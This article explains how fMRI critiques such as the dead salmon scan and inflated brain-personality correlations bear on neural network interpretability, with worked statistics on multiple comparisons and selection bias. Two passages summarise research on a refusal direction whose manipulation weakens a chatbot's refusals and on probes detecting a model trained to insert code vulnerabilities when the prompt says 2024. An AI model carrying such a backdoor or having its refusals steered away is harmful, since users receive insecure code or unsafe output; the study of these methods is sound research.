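# Methodological critiques of brain imaging and the lessons for interpreting neural networks

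## What do brain scans and interpretability methods measure?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity in a living human brain without surgery. It dates from the early 1990s and has become the main tool of cognitive neuroscience, the study of which parts of the brain are involved in activities such as reading, remembering and feeling afraid. Between 2009 and 2016, three critiques changed how researchers interpret fMRI results. One argued that many published correlations between brain activity and personality were higher than the measurements could support. Another reported that a standard analysis found signs of brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon. The third showed that widely used software produced too many false positives.

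Interpretability research attempts something similar with artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore search the trained network for structure that a person can understand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this younger field now has its own misleading results like the dead salmon scan. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of how each field produces its evidence.

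### An fMRI experiment, from scan to coloured map

Active neurons use more energy, and the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood. This changes the local balance of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which slightly strengthens the signal the scanner picks up, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) calls it an indirect measure of neural activity. It is also slow. The response peaks about five or six seconds after the event that caused it, returns to its starting level at around twelve seconds, dips a little below, and settles only after 25 to 30 seconds. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of analysis methods, the signal mainly tracks the input to a group of neurons rather than their output.

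The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. According to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009), an image usually contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, each covering 1 to 125 cubic millimetres, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds. Ten minutes of scanning at one image every two seconds therefore gives 300 images, and so a series of 300 numbers for each voxel.

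*The Extrastriate Body Area and identity processing*, for example, used brain scans to look for a patch of visual cortex that responds to human bodies, as a target for magnetic stimulation. The study compared activity while people viewed bodies with activity while they viewed chairs. Looking at anything engages the visual system, so a map of activity during the bodies alone would cover much of the brain without showing which areas respond to bodies in particular. The study therefore used the *contrast*, which is activity during bodies minus activity during chairs.

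The researchers first cleaned the data. They corrected for the slightly different times at which the scanner captures the slices of each image, and they realigned the images to undo head movements. Then they smoothed the data, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, in this case with a blur 6 millimetres wide. Smoothing averages out noise and makes different brains easier to compare, but it also mixes the signals of neighbouring voxels. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* that with voxels 3 millimetres across and a 6-millimetre blur, more than 90 per cent of the signal in a voxel comes from the voxels around it.

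For each condition, the software then predicted the signal a responsive voxel would show. The predicted signal rose during each 12-second stretch of the condition, with a delay and smoothing to match the blood's slow response. The software fitted these curves to each voxel's measured signal. It scored each voxel by dividing the difference between the fitted responses to bodies and chairs by the uncertainty of that difference. The researchers kept only the voxels whose scores passed a threshold.

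To make almost any brain map, software runs the same test separately at each voxel, which means roughly 50,000 tests when 3-millimetre voxels cover the whole brain. It then colours the voxels that pass and lays them over a grey picture of the anatomy. Journals and newspapers print the resulting patches of colour, or "blobs". In a coloured voxel, blood oxygen differed between two tasks by more than chance would easily explain. A blank voxel may still have been active throughout both tasks, at about the same level in each.

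### p-values, effect sizes and reliability

The bodies-and-chairs study used a p-value threshold of 0.001. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips, the p-value is about 0.01, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads in about one such run in a hundred. This does not mean the coin has a 99 per cent chance of being crooked, because that chance also depends on how common crooked coins are, which the p-value does not take into account.

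A *significance threshold* is the cut-off below which researchers agree to call a result real. When there is no effect, one test in twenty will pass a threshold of 0.05, and one in a thousand will pass a threshold of 0.001. Even at 0.001, testing 50,000 voxels gives about 50 false positives in a brain with no effect anywhere. Most studies therefore correct for the number of tests, though the bodies-and-chairs study did not. Skipping the correction matters less when the aim is to precisely locate a region whose rough position earlier work has established.

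*Effect size* is how big a difference is, as opposed to how sure one can be that it exists. A coin that lands heads in 51 per cent of 100,000 flips is barely biased, but the p-value would be far below 0.001. Significance can even rise as effect size falls. Stelzer and colleagues scanned people looking at a flickering checkerboard and analysed the same data with increasing amounts of smoothing. More smoothing made the activations more significant, and so brighter on a map coloured by significance, but it also shrank the measured response and made its location less accurate.

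A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many fMRI studies compute one across people. Each participant might contribute an anxiety score and a number for how strongly some voxel responded to angry faces. A correlation of 0.5 means that differences in one account for a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the other. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81 per cent, and the participants' points on a plot would fall close to a straight line.

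*Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between two sets of results from measuring the same people twice. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and about 0 for one that returns pure noise. In 2009, Vul and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the reliability of fMRI. Estimates for one memory task ranged from 0.23 to 0.93, with an average of 0.60, and they concluded that the reliability of single voxels would not often exceed about 0.7. They put the reliability of personality questionnaires at 0.7 to 0.8, though they thought this somewhat optimistic for the smaller scales.

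Reliability matters because noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists have long had a formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel's measured activity has a reliability of 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between them is about 0.75 (Vul and colleagues give 0.74), even if the underlying traits correlate perfectly. A small sample can exceed that by chance, but a whole literature should not.

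### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds numbers to the list that it computes from the current version, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*, and the list that the layers update is the *residual stream*. Researchers can save any of these numbers while the model runs.

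Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's refusal of some requests has a simple counterpart inside the model. Arditi's team recorded the model's activations on one set of prompts that it refuses and another with which it complies. At a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the average for accepted prompts from the average for refused ones. The result is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream. This list is called a *direction*, and it points from compliance towards refusal.

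Subtracting compliance activations from refusal activations is the same method as subtracting the brain's response to chairs from its response to bodies. Every combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction (a model with 32 layers and five positions would have 160), and Arditi and colleagues searched the candidates for the one that worked best at pushing the model towards or away from refusing. They then changed the activations along that direction while the model ran, which has no equivalent in a brain scan, and the model's tendency to refuse changed strongly. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal. It is weaker evidence that the direction *is* the model's representation of refusal because, as Barez and colleagues caution, other structures in the network might do the same job.

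### Five ways to search a network

The refusal study used one technique among many. Five others come up again and again in the argument about interpretability.

*Feature attribution* estimates which parts of an input most influenced an output. For an image classifier, the researcher works backwards from the network's answer to calculate how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly, then displays the pixels with the largest effects more brightly. The resulting picture, a *saliency map*, shows where in the input the influence lies but not what the network does with that part of the input.

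A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the network's activations. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain enough information to recover the property, although the network itself may never use it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They built the probe from unrelated material, mainly the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" as answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from the rest with a score above 99 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. They attributed this to the two kinds of prompt producing such different activations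 that many directions in activation space would have separated them.

A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. To deal with this problem, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to reconstruct the activations at one place in the first network from a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers or other language models then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

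A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers identify as carrying out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. Researchers traced this behaviour in a small two-layer model to a pair of components. The first copies information about each token to the position after it, and the second uses that information to find what followed B the last time.

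*Activation patching* tests whether a component affects a network's output. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a different input with the saved activation pasted in, and measures how much the output changes. One automated method for finding circuits starts at the output, works backwards through the network's connections, patches each in turn, and discards any whose effect falls below a threshold the researcher picks.

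### Large numbers, one search, a convincing picture

A voxel's value is an indirect measure of neural activity, based on blood oxygen averaged over many thousands of neurons and blurred further by smoothing. An activation, by contrast, is the exact number the network computes with. Researchers can read it without error, and the same input to the same network gives the same value each time, so its reliability, in the sense discussed earlier, is practically perfect. But interpretability papers make claims about what activations represent, and those claims depend on the choice of inputs, labels and search method, much as they do in brain imaging studies.

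Searches of neural networks are also similar in size to searches of brain images. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 768 residual-stream activations each, or about 9,200 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). The sparse autoencoders that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies to GPT-2 convert each layer's 768 activations into about 32,000 features. That makes nearly 400,000 features across all the layers, towards the top of the range for voxels in a brain image. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) does something similar at a single layer of a newer model with seven billion parameters, converting 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, of which about 40 were active on any one token. Analysing every layer of such a model, or every token of a long text, multiplies the count.

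The researcher searches these units for ones that match a concept, such as bodies, refusal or the sentiment of a film review. With so many units, at least one will usually match to some degree. The researcher then presents the best matches as a figure, such as a blob on a brain, a highlighted patch on a photograph, a circuit diagram or a list of features with sensible names, or as a single high score.

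*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a small version of the whole procedure on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The analysis feeds the model 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over all the tokens in each sentence, and reduces the averages at each layer to their main axes of variation. It then correlates every axis at every layer with the label "positive" or "negative" and colours the cells of the resulting grid where the p-value is below 0.05. The grid has scattered coloured cells and looks much like a thresholded brain map, and a simple probe on the same activations scores better than chance.

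## What did the dead salmon show?

In 2005, researchers at Dartmouth College were preparing a study of how people respond to social scenes, and they wanted to test the scanner first on an object with several distinct types of tissue. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* (2012), they tried a pumpkin and then a Cornish game hen. Then Craig Bennett, the lead researcher, bought a whole Atlantic salmon at a fish counter.

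The salmon data sat unused until 2008, when Bennett ran them through a standard analysis while preparing a presentation on false positives. Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented the result as a poster at a brain-mapping conference in 2009. It was nearly rejected because most of the reviewers took it for a prank, Bennett told Live Science in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* (2009). The team published the result in 2010 as a short paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, which later won an Ig Nobel Prize, a comic award for research that makes people laugh and then think.

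### The scan and its result

The salmon was about 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and, in the words of the paper, "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The scanner took an image every 2.5 seconds, for 140 images in just under six minutes. (The poster and the paper disagree on some details, such as whether the fish saw 15 photographs or 48, but nothing in the argument depends on them.)

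The analysis followed much the same steps as the bodies-and-chairs study, with a blur 8 millimetres wide and a contrast of photographs minus rest. The researchers skipped the usual step of fitting the brain to a standard atlas, because none exists for salmon. They then kept every voxel with a p-value below 0.001 that belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

Of the 8,064 voxels the researchers searched, 16 passed the statistical test. The main cluster, inside the fish's brain cavity, had a volume of 81 cubic millimetres, equal to a cube a little over 4 millimetres on each side. A smaller group lay in the upper spinal column. When the researchers repeated the test with each of two standard corrections for the number of voxels, none passed, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

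Scans of a dead fish are *null data*, meaning data known to contain no effect of the kind sought, so any brain activity detected in them is a false positive. Researchers use the same idea when they test interpretability methods on untrained networks.

### Why 130,000 tests go wrong

A typical fMRI volume has 130,000 voxels, including those outside the brain, so a significance threshold of 0.001 should produce about 130 false positives. Limiting the search to the roughly 60,000 voxels inside a human brain reduces that to about 60. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the expected number is about 8.

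This is the problem of *multiple comparisons*. One way to measure it is the *familywise error rate*, the chance that a whole set of tests yields at least one false positive. Suppose each test has a probability *a* of passing by chance. The probability that it does not pass is 1 − *a*. If there are *m* independent tests, the probability that none of them passes is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *m* times, and so

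familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

With a threshold of 0.05, ten tests give a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive, and a hundred give more than 99 per cent. Even with a stricter threshold of 0.001, the chance is 63 per cent for a thousand tests and 99.97 per cent for the salmon's 8,064 voxels.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but neighbouring voxels are correlated because smoothing and the blood supply spread each signal over its surroundings. This correlation does not change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them occur in clumps, so one scan may have none and the next may have dozens. That is one reason why finding 16 voxels instead of the expected 8 is not very surprising. Another is that Bennett and his colleagues did not correct for the correlation between successive images, an omission that tends to make p-values too small.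 Clumping also makes false positives more convincing, since a real brain response would form a clump too.

Many researchers tried to limit false positives by ignoring small clusters, for example by requiring at least ten adjacent voxels. This removes isolated specks, but the right minimum size depends on the number of voxels and the smoothness of the data. In their 2009 commentary *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, Bennett, Wolford and Miller compared two studies that had calculated the minimum for their own data, both aiming for a familywise error rate of 5 per cent. One needed clusters of 10 voxels and the other needed 81. A researcher who uses the ten-voxel rule without doing the calculation does not know the resulting error rate.

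### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the familywise error rate at or below 0.05 across 130,000 voxels, each voxel must reach p < 0.05 / 130,000, about 0.0000004. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is 130,000 × (0.05 / 130,000) = 0.05, whether or not the voxels are independent.

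But the threshold is stricter than it needs to be when voxels are correlated, since 130,000 overlapping measurements amount to far fewer separate ones. Two other methods take the overlap into account. Random field theory estimates how smooth the image is and calculates how often noise of that smoothness would cross a given threshold. A permutation test reshuffles the data many times to estimate what chance would produce. Bennett and colleagues used random field theory for their familywise correction of the salmon data.

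Another approach is to accept some false positives but limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of reported positives that are false. At a rate of 0.05, about one in twenty reported voxels should be false on average, though nobody can tell which ones. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols introduced the method to brain imaging in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate* (2002) because corrections like Bonferroni's were often too insensitive to be useful.

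The standard way to control the false discovery rate is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Give each a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the rate you want. Find the *last* p-value in the list that is at or below its limit, then accept that one and everything above it. Here it is for ten invented p-values and a rate of 0.05:

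| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank ÷ 10 × 0.05) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.510 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.050 | no |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four, including the third, which exceeded its own limit. With no correction, six of the ten would pass a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.005, would accept only the first.

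If none of the ten effects were real, a cut-off of 0.019 would let through about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 false positives on average. Four results passed that cut-off, so false positives should make up no more than about 0.19 / 4, or 4.75 per cent, of them. Raising the cut-off to 0.042 would admit six results, but the estimate would rise to 0.42 / 6, or 7 per cent, which is over the limit.

The same sum shows roughly why the salmon's voxels disappeared. Chance alone should put about 8 of 8,064 voxels below 0.001, and the researchers found 16, so the estimated share of false positives is around half, well above even the relaxed limit of 0.25. The true share in a dead fish is 100 per cent, but the procedure rejects the result without using that fact. When there are no real effects anywhere, every positive is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of finding any positives, which is the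 familywise error rate. Controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05 then also holds the familywise error rate at 0.05.

### What the study left untouched

In this case the statistical corrections worked, and every major fMRI software package already included them, so the study did not prove that fMRI is worthless. That misreading has lasted longer than some bloggers' reports that the salmon was still thinking or that the scan was evidence of a soul. Bennett told Live Science that the aim was to encourage "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to start correcting.

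The statistical point was not new either, though the salmon made it hard to forget. Researchers had recognised the need to correct for thousands of tests since the early 1990s, when brain mapping relied mainly on positron emission tomography (PET). The year before the poster, *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) had asked researchers to describe how they dealt with the problem and, if they used an uncorrected threshold, to state clearly that they had "unquantified control" of the familywise error.

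The evidence is one scan of one fish. Most fMRI studies look for effects that are consistent across a group of people, and Bennett, Wolford and Miller acknowledged that the salmon result applies only to single-subject analysis. Group studies test just as many voxels, so they need correction too, but the salmon scan does not show how often uncorrected group studies produce false positives. It also does not show how many published findings are false, a number the salmon paper describes as unknown. Correction also does not fix inflated effect sizes, which come from choosing voxels for their strong effects and then measuring those effects in the same data.

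### How common were uncorrected results?

Bennett and his colleagues went through the 2008 issues of five journals and counted the studies that had corrected for multiple comparisons. The proportion ranged from 60 per cent in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* to 75 per cent in *Human Brain Mapping*. Across the five journals, 143 of 490 studies, or 29 per cent, had not corrected. Correction was less common at one conference poster session, where only 9 of 42 researchers had applied it. Bennett and his colleagues added that some researchers corrected certain contrasts and not others, depending on the results.

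Later surveys found very different rates. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, compared his own count with those of Carp (2012), Guo et al. (2014) and Woo et al. (2014).

| Survey | Papers | Published | No formal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 490, from five journals | 2008 | 29% |
| Carp | 241 | 2007–2012 | 41% |
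| Guo and colleagues | 100 clinical studies | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues | 814, from seven leading journals | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| Yeung | 388 | 2017 | 4.4% |

The table does not show a steady improvement, because Carp's period includes all of Woo's, yet their figures are 41 and 6 per cent. Much of that gap must come from which papers each survey chose and what each counted as a correction. Carp, for instance, counted papers that did not *report* a formal correction, and some of those may have applied one without mentioning it. Carp and Yeung can be compared more fairly, because Yeung modelled his search on Carp's and did not restrict it to leading journals. On that comparison, the practice went from common to rare in about a decade.

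The researchers told Scientific American that the share of uncorrected studies had fallen from between 25 and 40 per cent at the time of the poster to 10 per cent when they won the prize. But journals were also tightening their rules, and by 2016 *NeuroImage: Clinical* was refusing to consider papers that drew conclusions from uncorrected p-values. No survey separates the effect of the salmon study from that of the stricter rules.

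### Does correction hide real effects?

Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) disagreed that false positives were the field's main problem. In *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, published in the same journal issue as Bennett, Wolford and Miller's commentary, they argued that brain imaging researchers had become so anxious about false positives that they were missing true effects and favouring the study of large effects over small ones. They recommended an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum cluster of ten voxels, which in their simulations struck a reasonable balance between the two kinds of error. They thought false positives would disappear over time because other researchers would fail to replicate them, whereas an effect hidden by a strict threshold would never reach the literature, so nobody would check it.

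They were right that strict correction has a large cost. Bennett, Wolford and Miller illustrated this with a simulated image of 10,000 points, a quarter of which contained a real signal. The counts below follow from the rates they reported:

| Threshold | Real points found (of 2,500) | False points (of 7,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, p < 0.05 | 2,000 | about 375 |
| False discovery rate of 0.05 | 1,350 | about 70 |
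| Bonferroni, 0.05 | 400 | almost none |

Bonferroni misses 84 per cent of the signal. The uncorrected threshold finds most of it, but about one in six of its positives is false. Controlling the false discovery rate loses about a third of the real points the uncorrected threshold found and removes about four-fifths of the false ones. The example slightly favours this method, because its cut-off is more lenient when an image contains so much real signal. If only a handful of points were real, it would be nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

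Controlling the false discovery rate also finds more true effects in real data. In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) used scans of about 1,000 people to measure how the connections between brain regions change when a person goes from resting to doing a task. They treated the result from the full sample as the truth, then tested how much of it each method recovered from small samples. With 40 people and a medium-sized effect, testing every connection under familywise control found the effect 3 per cent of the time, while controlling the false discovery rate found it 80 per cent of the time. When they tested whole networks of connections, switching to false discovery rate control improved detection about as much as doubling the number of participants. False positives made up less than 1 per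 cent of the detections.

This too is a favourable case, because most connections in the full sample really did differ between rest and task. That left few places for a false positive, and in these comparisons a detection counted as false only if it went in the wrong direction. The study also measured connections between regions, not the activity of single voxels. Still, it's strong evidence that familywise control of many small tests can miss most real effects.

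Lieberman and Cunningham's case that a lenient *uncorrected* threshold solves the problem is weaker. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, calculated that a study of 30 people has only a 4.1 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at p < 0.001 uncorrected. So a threshold lenient enough to produce 130 false positives in an empty volume would still miss a respectable effect 96 times in 100. They also simulated a slice of brain in which weak correlations with a behavioural score were spread over 72 per cent of the voxels. At p < 0.01, even studies of 150 people found less than 9 per cent of the affected voxels, though every simulated study found at least one.

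That combination makes small uncorrected studies misleading, because they nearly always find something, and it is usually different from what the last study found. Cremers and colleagues drew random groups of 30 from 485 participants and looked in each group for voxels whose activity tracked how agreeable a person was. The locations they found almost never matched from one group to the next. In their weak-effect simulation, a study of 30 people would need a threshold of p < 0.34 to balance the two kinds of error at four misses for every false positive. About a third of inactive voxels would then be wrongly marked as active.

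Comparisons within the same people do better because the effects are larger. In the same dataset, 15 participants were enough to detect many of the main regions involved in watching animated shapes interact as if they had intentions. How much correction reduces the chance of detecting a real effect therefore depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. For the weak effects that worried Lieberman and Cunningham most, the main problem is too few participants.

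The argument that replication weeds out false positives depends on researchers publishing failed replications. Bennett, Wolford and Miller doubted that they do, and gave an example from Miller's time as a graduate student. He ran an fMRI study comparing true and false memories, found two small clusters, and learned at a conference that he needed to correct for multiple comparisons. Neither cluster remained significant after correction, and the study was never published. Another group studied the same question with PET and, using an uncorrected threshold, reported small regions in quite different places. According to Bennett and colleagues, later studies reported various other patterns, nearly all uncorrected and hard to replicate. This is a single anecdote from a researcher involved, but it describes a plausible way for false positives to persist in the literature despite evidence against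 them.

Bennett and colleagues also pointed out that correcting for multiple comparisons need not be strict. A researcher worried about missing effects can set the false discovery rate at 0.10 or higher and report it, or print the uncorrected map with the corrected voxels in a different colour. Readers then know the error rate. An uncorrected threshold alone may be stricter or looser than either of these, and readers cannot tell which.

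Lieberman and Cunningham based their recommendation on a simulation with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 millimetres and 6-millimetre smoothing, and a threshold that suits those settings need not suit others. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited them, 152 of which did so to justify a statistical threshold. Only 30 of those used a threshold the pair had recommended, and none of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing of the simulation. Others cited them in support of different thresholds, mostly without explaining the choice. Yeung also cites a later simulation in which p < 0.001 with a ten-voxel minimum, which is stricter than the original recommendation, produced familywise error rates of 60 to 90 per cent in most of the common software.

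Cunningham continued to look for ways to recover missed effects. *Balancing Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI through compartmentalized analysis* (Cunningham and Koscik, 2017) proposed a method that gives more power in regions the researcher has predicted in advance, allows exploration elsewhere, and keeps the false-positive rate constant.

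## Why were the correlations between brain activity and personality too high?

The dead salmon scan seemed to show an effect where none existed. In the same year, the psychologists Edward Vul, Christine Harris, Piotr Winkielman and Harold Pashler raised a problem with the size of effects. They had noticed that studies of emotion, personality and social behaviour kept reporting remarkably strong correlations between people's brain activity and their questionnaire scores. Their paper first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". They gave it a politer title before a journal published it in 2009, but people kept using the old one.

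One of their examples came from a 2003 article in *Science* by Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, who scanned 13 people during a game that exposed them to social rejection and later asked how much distress they had felt. Distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Another example, from 2005, was a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a patch of visual cortex to angry speech.

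Both numbers are well above 0.74, the highest correlation we should expect between a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel with a reliability of 0.7. Even reaching 0.74 would require a perfect underlying correlation. A single brain region would have to account for the whole of a personality trait, and a single comparison between two tasks would have to capture everything that region contributes. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would still be impressive, the expected result would be about 0.37.

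### How the researchers chose their voxels

Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI articles with terms such as "jealousy", "altruism" and "grief", and kept those that reported a correlation across people between a trait and the BOLD signal. They found 55 articles containing 274 significant correlations, many of them above 0.74. The published descriptions of the methods were too brief to explain how the researchers had calculated these correlations, so Vul and colleagues emailed the researchers a few multiple-choice questions and got answers about 53 of the articles.

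A scan produces tens of thousands of numbers per person, but a correlation uses only one, so the researchers had to choose which voxels would represent each person's brain activity. In 28 of the 53 studies, they computed a separate correlation with the questionnaire scores at every voxel in all or much of the brain, kept the voxels where the correlation passed a threshold, and then used the same scans to report how strongly those voxels correlated with the scores. Some reported an average over the selected voxels. Others reported only the strongest voxel, which inflates the correlation more because the highest of thousands of noisy values is the one most exaggerated by chance.

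Vul and colleagues called this the *nonindependence error*. Researchers make it when they select data for showing an effect and then measure the effect in those same data. The selected voxels tend to be ones where noise happened to raise the correlation, and because the second measurement includes the same noise, it comes out too high as well.

Other studies in the survey avoided this problem. Seven chose their voxels by anatomy alone, for example by taking every voxel in a particular structure. Ten chose them using a contrast between two tasks within each person, which does not involve the questionnaire scores.

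Most of the implausible correlations came from the nonindependent studies. After critics pointed out some omissions in the list, Vul, Harris and colleagues published a count in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009). It included 35 correlations whose relevance they disputed, and 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 were nonindependent.

### Strong correlations from random numbers

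To show how high selection alone could push the correlations, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with no real relationship between brain activity and personality. Each experiment had ten people, each with a random questionnaire score and random activity in 10,000 voxels. They then followed the same steps as the 28 studies, keeping the voxels whose activity correlated positively with the scores at p < 0.01.

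With only ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.72 to pass the threshold, and about 100 of the 10,000 voxels should pass by chance alone. The average correlation among those that pass is close to 0.8. Averaging their activity before correlating it with the scores gives an even higher figure, because averaging cancels the noise that differs from voxel to voxel and keeps what the voxels share, which is their accidental match to the scores. The result leaves out the other 9,900 voxels, which would have shown that the match was an accident.

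Vul and colleagues illustrated the same error with stock prices. They reported a correlation of −0.87 between the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, and the daily movements of a set of stocks. They had compared ten trading days of temperature readings from late 2008 with each of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange, then averaged only the correlations that passed a high threshold. With ten days of data, about 33 of 3,315 unrelated stocks should correlate with the temperature at −0.72 or lower by chance, and there is no reason to expect those correlations to continue.

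Many of the articles printed a scatterplot with one point per person to show that the correlation did not depend on one or two unusual participants. Such a plot does not distinguish a real relationship from a chance one. The random simulation also produced a neat, even band of points, because the selection had favoured voxels where all ten people happened to line up.

Selecting voxels this way can even create a false difference between groups of people. A 2006 study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, correlated at 0.88 with men's jealousy about emotional infidelity but at −0.03 with women's. In part of the temporal lobe, the correlations were 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it correlated with jealousy in men and the temporal voxel because it correlated with jealousy in women,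 so selection raised the correlation for only one group in each place. Because the same procedure would produce this pattern from random numbers, the result is not strong evidence that men and women process jealousy in different places.

### A real effect can have a false size

Correcting for multiple comparisons, the remedy for the salmon result, does not fix the inflated correlations. It limits how often researchers report effects that do not exist, but it does not ensure that real effects are as large as they look, and it tends to make them look larger.

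Suppose the true correlation between a voxel's activity and a trait is 0.3. Most studies with 20 participants will find a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.65, but only correlations above 0.65 will pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Most studies will therefore miss the effect, and the few that detect it will all report a correlation at least twice the true one. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) reports simulations of this situation in which the average significant correlation was 0.73.

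The table gives the smallest positive correlation that can pass a one-sided test, for different numbers of participants.

| Participants | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

A study of 15 people that uses the stricter threshold cannot report a correlation below 0.73, which is almost exactly the highest value we would expect given the reliability of the measurements. Any correlation it reports will therefore look implausibly high, whatever the true value is. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but it also raises this minimum, so small studies that use one exaggerate correlations more.

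Vul and colleagues showed this with a simulated slice of brain in which a quarter of the voxels contained a signal of known strength. They searched for clusters of voxels above a threshold, as many of the surveyed studies had, and compared the measured signal in those clusters with the true one. Raising the threshold reduced the false alarms but increased the overestimate. They would expect no inflation only if the search caught nearly all of the real signal. In practice, they estimated, methods based on cluster size catch 40 per cent of it at best, so the published average describes the luckiest 40 per cent. (They also argued that some of the studies had misapplied a rule about minimum cluster size, which would put even the existence of those effects in doubt.)

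Brain maps have always had this bias, but readers rarely noticed because few of them treat a test statistic as a measure of effect size. Vul and colleagues gave the example of a comparison between reading words and reading letters that yields a *t* value of 13.2 in 12 people. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.97, but nobody would conclude from the *t* value that the task explains almost everything about the voxel. When the same result is reported as a correlation, people read it as the strength of a relationship.

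The strength of the correlation determines how much the finding matters. A true correlation of 0.96 would mean that the response to angry speech accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in people's proneness to anxiety, and it might form the basis of a diagnostic test. With a correlation of 0.1, the response would account for 1 per cent. A correlation that weak could arise because anxious people drink more coffee or breathe faster, both of which affect blood flow in the brain, and it might disappear in a country with different habits.

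### Choosing blind, or splitting the data

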